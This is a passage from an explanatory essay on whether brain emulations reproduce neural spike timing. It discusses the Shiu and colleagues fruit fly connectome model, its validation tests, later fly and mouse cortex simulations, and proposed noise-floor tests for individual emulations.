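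Comparing neurons one at a time can also be misleading. If every neuron in a copy fires a millisecond late, their timing relative to one another is unchanged, but a neuron that fires 100 well-separated spikes still has a distance of 100 from the original when q is 1. That neuron's distance would be the same if it alone were late, which could do much more harm.

### Levels of detail and time steps

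Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap listed eleven levels of detail for a brain model, from whole mental functions to quantum physics. The levels in between include, from coarser to finer, networks of spiking neurons, the electrical behaviour of different parts of each cell, and the cell's chemistry. Finer levels generally include faster processes, so the model has to advance in shorter steps of simulated time.

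The amount of computation rises quickly as models become more detailed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron can take only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates how a cell's sodium and potassium channels open and close, takes between a few hundred and well over a thousand. Simulations of individual atoms usually cover only picoseconds to nanoseconds, but an ion channel may take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such simulations to help researchers set the parameters of simpler models rather than to emulate a brain.

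A simulation's time step can itself cause timing errors. In a simple program that checks each neuron's voltage once per step, a neuron that reaches its threshold partway through a step fires at the end of it, on average about half a step late. A signal that passes through eight neurons would arrive about 4 milliseconds late with steps of 1 millisecond, or about 0.4 milliseconds late with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. These errors do not average out, because they are all delays. More accurate methods can estimate when the neuron crossed its threshold within the step.

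Changing the time step can also change how a model neuron behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues warn of this in the Izhikevich model, which produces more varied firing patterns than the leaky neuron but needs modestly more computation. Modellers therefore need to check that their results stay the same when they shorten the step.

### A model of a whole fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses from the wiring diagram of one female fruit fly. Each neuron has a voltage v, measured in millivolts above its resting level, and a synaptic drive g that pulls the voltage up or down. With time in milliseconds, the equations are

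dv/dt = (g − v)/20, dg/dt = −g/5.

When a sending cell fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells, or falls by that amount if the sending cell is inhibitory. The receiving cell fires when v reaches 7 millivolts, then resets and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

The wiring diagram supplied the number of synapses, and software predicted which neurons were inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues took the time constants from earlier studies and used the same ones for every neuron. They adjusted only the strength of a synapse, setting it so that when the sugar-sensing cells fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

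In Shiu and colleagues' model, every spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next cell, whether the two cells are neighbours or on opposite sides of the brain. This figure comes from a study of synapses that release glutamate, although software predicted that more than half of the brain's neurons use acetylcholine. The paper doesn't give a time step, but its simulator, Brian 2, defaults to 0.1 milliseconds. Simulating one second took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

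These numbers make the model neurons much less sensitive to small timing differences than the leaky neuron in the earlier examples. That neuron's voltage jumped as soon as a spike arrived, whereas an input to the fly model takes about 9 milliseconds to reach its peak effect. Solving the equations for two equal inputs shows how much their combined peak drops when they arrive at different times.

| Gap between the inputs | Drop in the peak, earlier leaky neuron | Drop in the peak, fly model |
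|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 ms | 32% | 10% |

A 1-millisecond error rarely decides whether a cell in the fly model fires, though it can change when the cell fires. The same may not be true of real fly neurons, because the result depends on time constants that Shiu and colleagues did not measure separately for each cell type.

### What Shiu and colleagues tested

Shiu and colleagues activated chosen neurons in the model and recorded which others fired. They then used light to activate or silence neurons of the same types in living flies, and observed the flies' behaviour or imaged the activity of other neurons.

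In one test, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of cell. The model predicted that 11 would make the motor neuron fire, and 10 of these did make flies extend the relevant part of the proboscis. Four of the other 95 did too, so the model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. However, predicting that no cell type would have this effect would have been right 87 per cent of the time. Across all 164 predictions that they could check, the model was right 91 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent excluding this test.

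The connections contributed to the model's success. With the real wiring, activating the sugar-sensing cells always made the motor neuron fire. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

None of these tests measured spike times. The calcium images of taste neurons were taken less than once a second, and the flies in the activation tests had five seconds to respond. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model may get precise dynamics wrong and that its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

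The modellers made synapses 30 per cent stronger or weaker and found that most predictions stayed the same. They did not vary the transmission delay or the membrane time constant, because they expected this mainly to raise or lower overall firing rates. That is reasonable for predicting which neurons respond to sugar, but it would not be enough for a circuit that detects the direction of movement, where the order and spacing of signals can determine the output.

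### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram shows how long an axon is, but not how fast spikes travel along it. Suppose two axons in a fly's brain are 0.1 and 1 millimetre long. At half a metre per second, their conduction delays are 0.2 and 2 milliseconds, and at half that speed they are 0.4 and 4 milliseconds. In a model that uses one fixed delay for every connection, spikes that start together along both axons arrive together. The model may therefore produce coincidences that don't happen in the fly and miss some that do.

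The diagram does not show ongoing activity either. Neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model are silent until something stimulates them, whereas real neurons often receive steady background input. In the model, spikes arriving together at 200 excitatory synapses make a resting cell fire after about 4.3 milliseconds. If background input held the cell 3 millivolts above rest, the same spikes would make it fire after about 1.8 milliseconds. Leaving out background input could cause a timing error larger than the millisecond at issue in the earlier examples.

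Repeated spikes can also strengthen or weaken a synapse over milliseconds to seconds, but in this fly model synaptic strength is fixed. Anatomy may help with part of this problem. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 study of mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength, but size alone does not show how that strength will change during a burst of spikes.

Slow chemical signals are harder to infer from a wiring diagram because they can travel outside synapses. The fly model wrongly predicted that a neuron called Usnea would not affect feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea releases neuropeptides, small protein-like signalling molecules. When they reduced the activity of a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, it affected feeding much as silencing Usnea did. In worms, researchers measured signalling between 23,433 pairs of neurons and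 found that the spread of signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some signals travelled outside the synapses.

Modellers can also infer missing time constants by training a model to perform a task. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of the fly's visual system by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, which had about 45,000 non-spiking neurons. Lappalainen's team trained it on film clips, adjusting the time constant of each cell type until the model could detect motion. The model then reproduced several known properties of the real circuit, including how some cells respond to movement in particular directions. The time constants could still be wrong, since different combinations of values can produce similar results.

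### Newer fly models and the claims of 2026

Several groups have adapted Shiu and colleagues' model for faster hardware. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a simplified version on neuromorphic chips. About 20 sugar-sensing neurons received random input 150 times a second, so spike times differed from run to run, and the researchers compared each neuron's average firing rate over many runs instead of its spike times. This is a sensible check that the chips are running the right model, but two networks can have the same firing rates and different patterns of synchrony. *FPGAFly* (2026) reports fitting a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons onto a single reprogrammable chip.

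Others have used the model to study more of the nervous system. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) simulates input to one eye and follows the activity through the brain to find which visual neurons respond to which orientations. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) adds the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. It uses Shiu and colleagues' neuron equations and parameters unchanged.

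The new model uses the same numbers with a different wiring diagram. In this diagram, a Kenyon cell, a type of neuron involved in memory, has about 37 outgoing synaptic links on average, compared with about 200 in an earlier diagram. The model does not correct for this difference, so some cells may receive much weaker input and fire later or not at all.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model was based on Shiu and colleagues' work, and that Eon had not yet released the connection to the body, which was the new part. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* said the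 earlier model had predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure matches the test of 106 cell types, which measured whether part of the proboscis extended, not how a fly walks or grooms.

Tuthill and colleagues connected a virtual fly to a worm's nervous system and it walked realistically, which is a good reason not to judge Eon's model by its movements alone. The same caution applies to a popular video from September 2026 in which a virtual fly played Beat Saber, a game about slicing blocks in time to music. According to Mineault, the demo's creator said it was overtrained on one track and did not work on others. A player that has learned one track can hit every beat without having a fly's neural timing.

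### Models of the mouse and rat cortex

In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). The Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* describes how the simulation divides each neuron into many compartments and calculates the voltage in each one.

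When a model divides each neuron into compartments, some delays emerge from the model itself. A voltage change at the tip of a branch takes time to spread to the cell body, so a synapse's position affects when its input arrives. The fly model treats each neuron as a single point, so it leaves this effect out. A compartmental model still needs the right electrical properties for each branch and the right speed for spikes travelling between cells.

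*Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation* reports that simulating one second of activity in the mouse brain model took up to 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that the work showed such simulations were technically feasible, not that the model was complete or accurate. Making it biologically realistic would require much more experimental data.

Researchers have compared smaller models of cortex more closely with recordings. In 2020, an Allen Institute team simulated part of the mouse visual cortex and adjusted the connections until firing in each layer resembled electrode recordings. The Blue Brain Project built a model of rat cortex by placing simulated cells in a volume and connecting them where their branches came close. Nolte and colleagues used a smaller model from the same project for their experiment on chaos.

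| Model | Number of neurons | What researchers compared with real animals |
|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, Shiu and colleagues | 127,400 | Which neurons responded, and whether flies extended the proboscis or groomed |
| Mouse visual cortex, Allen Institute | About 231,000 | Average firing rates and preferred directions and orientations |
| Rat cortex, Blue Brain Project | 4.2 million | Activity after a whisker moved, at a scale of milliseconds |

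The Blue Brain comparison is the most relevant to timing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulated activity agreed with recordings from living animals on the scale of milliseconds. But the researchers tested the model with whisker movements, which mainly activate the barrel cortex, while the model represents a different part of the touch cortex. Agreement in the overall response also doesn't mean each cell fired at the right moment, since errors in different cells can cancel out.

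### A typical animal and a particular one

Shiu and colleagues built their model from one fly's wiring diagram, took its time constants from other studies, and tested its predictions on other flies. Their results support the model as an account of circuits that many fruit flies share, but do not show that it captures what was distinctive about the mapped fly. Even genetically identical flies can have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right. Nobody can check whether the model reproduces the mapped fly's habits, because making the diagram required slicing up her brain.

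Wiring varies between individuals too. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. The first wiring diagram of a worm, published in 1986, combined sections from several animals. Such a composite may be a useful guide to the species without matching any individual worm.

To copy one animal, researchers would have to record its brain activity, then map its brain after death. The MICrONS project did this for part of a mouse's visual cortex. It recorded about 75,000 neurons over six days, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the tissue. But it took only 6 to 10 readings a second, at least 100 milliseconds apart. The data connect one individual's wiring with its activity, but they are too coarse to test whether a model's neurons fire at the right millisecond.

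Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping one whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years, but argues that newer methods could do it in about five years for $100 million. A second mouse would need its own map and recordings.

Researchers can predict some of an individual brain's activity without copying its wiring. In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on the responses of mouse visual neurons to films. They trained the network's central part on data from eight mice. To adapt the network to a new mouse, they kept this part fixed and retrained only the parts that handled that mouse's inputs and individual neurons. The adapted network predicted the mouse's responses to films that were not in its training data. The network is a simulation rather than an emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because it does not reproduce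 the internal causes of the mouse's responses.

Fitting a model to one human is harder still. The review *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a spiking model of one hemisphere of the human cortex, but says that the number of quantities involved and the computation needed to run it make it difficult to fit to a particular person. Simpler models that average over large groups of neurons are easier to fit, but they cannot reproduce the timing of individual spikes because they don't represent individual spikes.

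### The individual's own variation as a yardstick

Even a perfect copy of a brain could not repeat every spike, because the original would not either. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed tolerating errors smaller than the brain's noise floor, which is how much its activity varies across repeats of the same trial.

Researchers could apply this idea using spike-train distances. They could show an animal the same film many times and measure the distances between its responses to different showings. They could then compare these with the distances between the animal's responses and the copy's, and between the animal's responses and those of others of its species. A good copy's responses should be about as close to the animal's as the animal's own are to each other. If they are no closer than another animal's would be, the copy is at best a model of the species.

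Researchers can partly solve the problem of choosing q by repeating the comparison with many values. If the copy passes with all of them, they don't need to choose. If it passes only when q is small, it reproduces the rough pattern of firing but not the finer timing, and someone still has to decide whether that is good enough.

The yardstick can miss a systematic delay. Suppose a neuron fires three well-separated spikes in each trial, and each spike's time varies with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds. When q is 0.1, two of the neuron's trials are about 1.02 apart on average. A copy with the same noise, but with every spike 1 millisecond later, is about 1.04 from the original on average. That difference would be easy to overlook, but the delay could bias learning. Averaging each spike's time over many trials would reveal the delay much more clearly.

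The standard is also easy to meet when the animal varies a lot, especially if some of its apparent noise is a response to something the researchers did not measure, such as hunger.

Such a test is not yet possible for a whole brain, because no method has captured individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Most neurons in the worm, the best-mapped animal, probably do not spike, so a test of its copy would have to compare gradual voltage changes instead.

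ZAPBench, one of the most advanced existing tests, uses recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. A model receives 10 seconds of activity and must predict the next 30. Its score is the average error for each neuron. Because the recordings have only one reading per second, the test couldn't detect a delay of a millisecond.

Even with better recordings, a copy could match an animal's usual activity for the wrong reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend also testing how models respond when researchers alter the activity of particular neurons. To test timing, researchers could make the same small shift in the animal and in the copy. A good emulation of one of Srivastava and Sober's finches, including its breathing muscles, should show the same change in air pressure as the bird when the middle of the three pulses moves by a few milliseconds.
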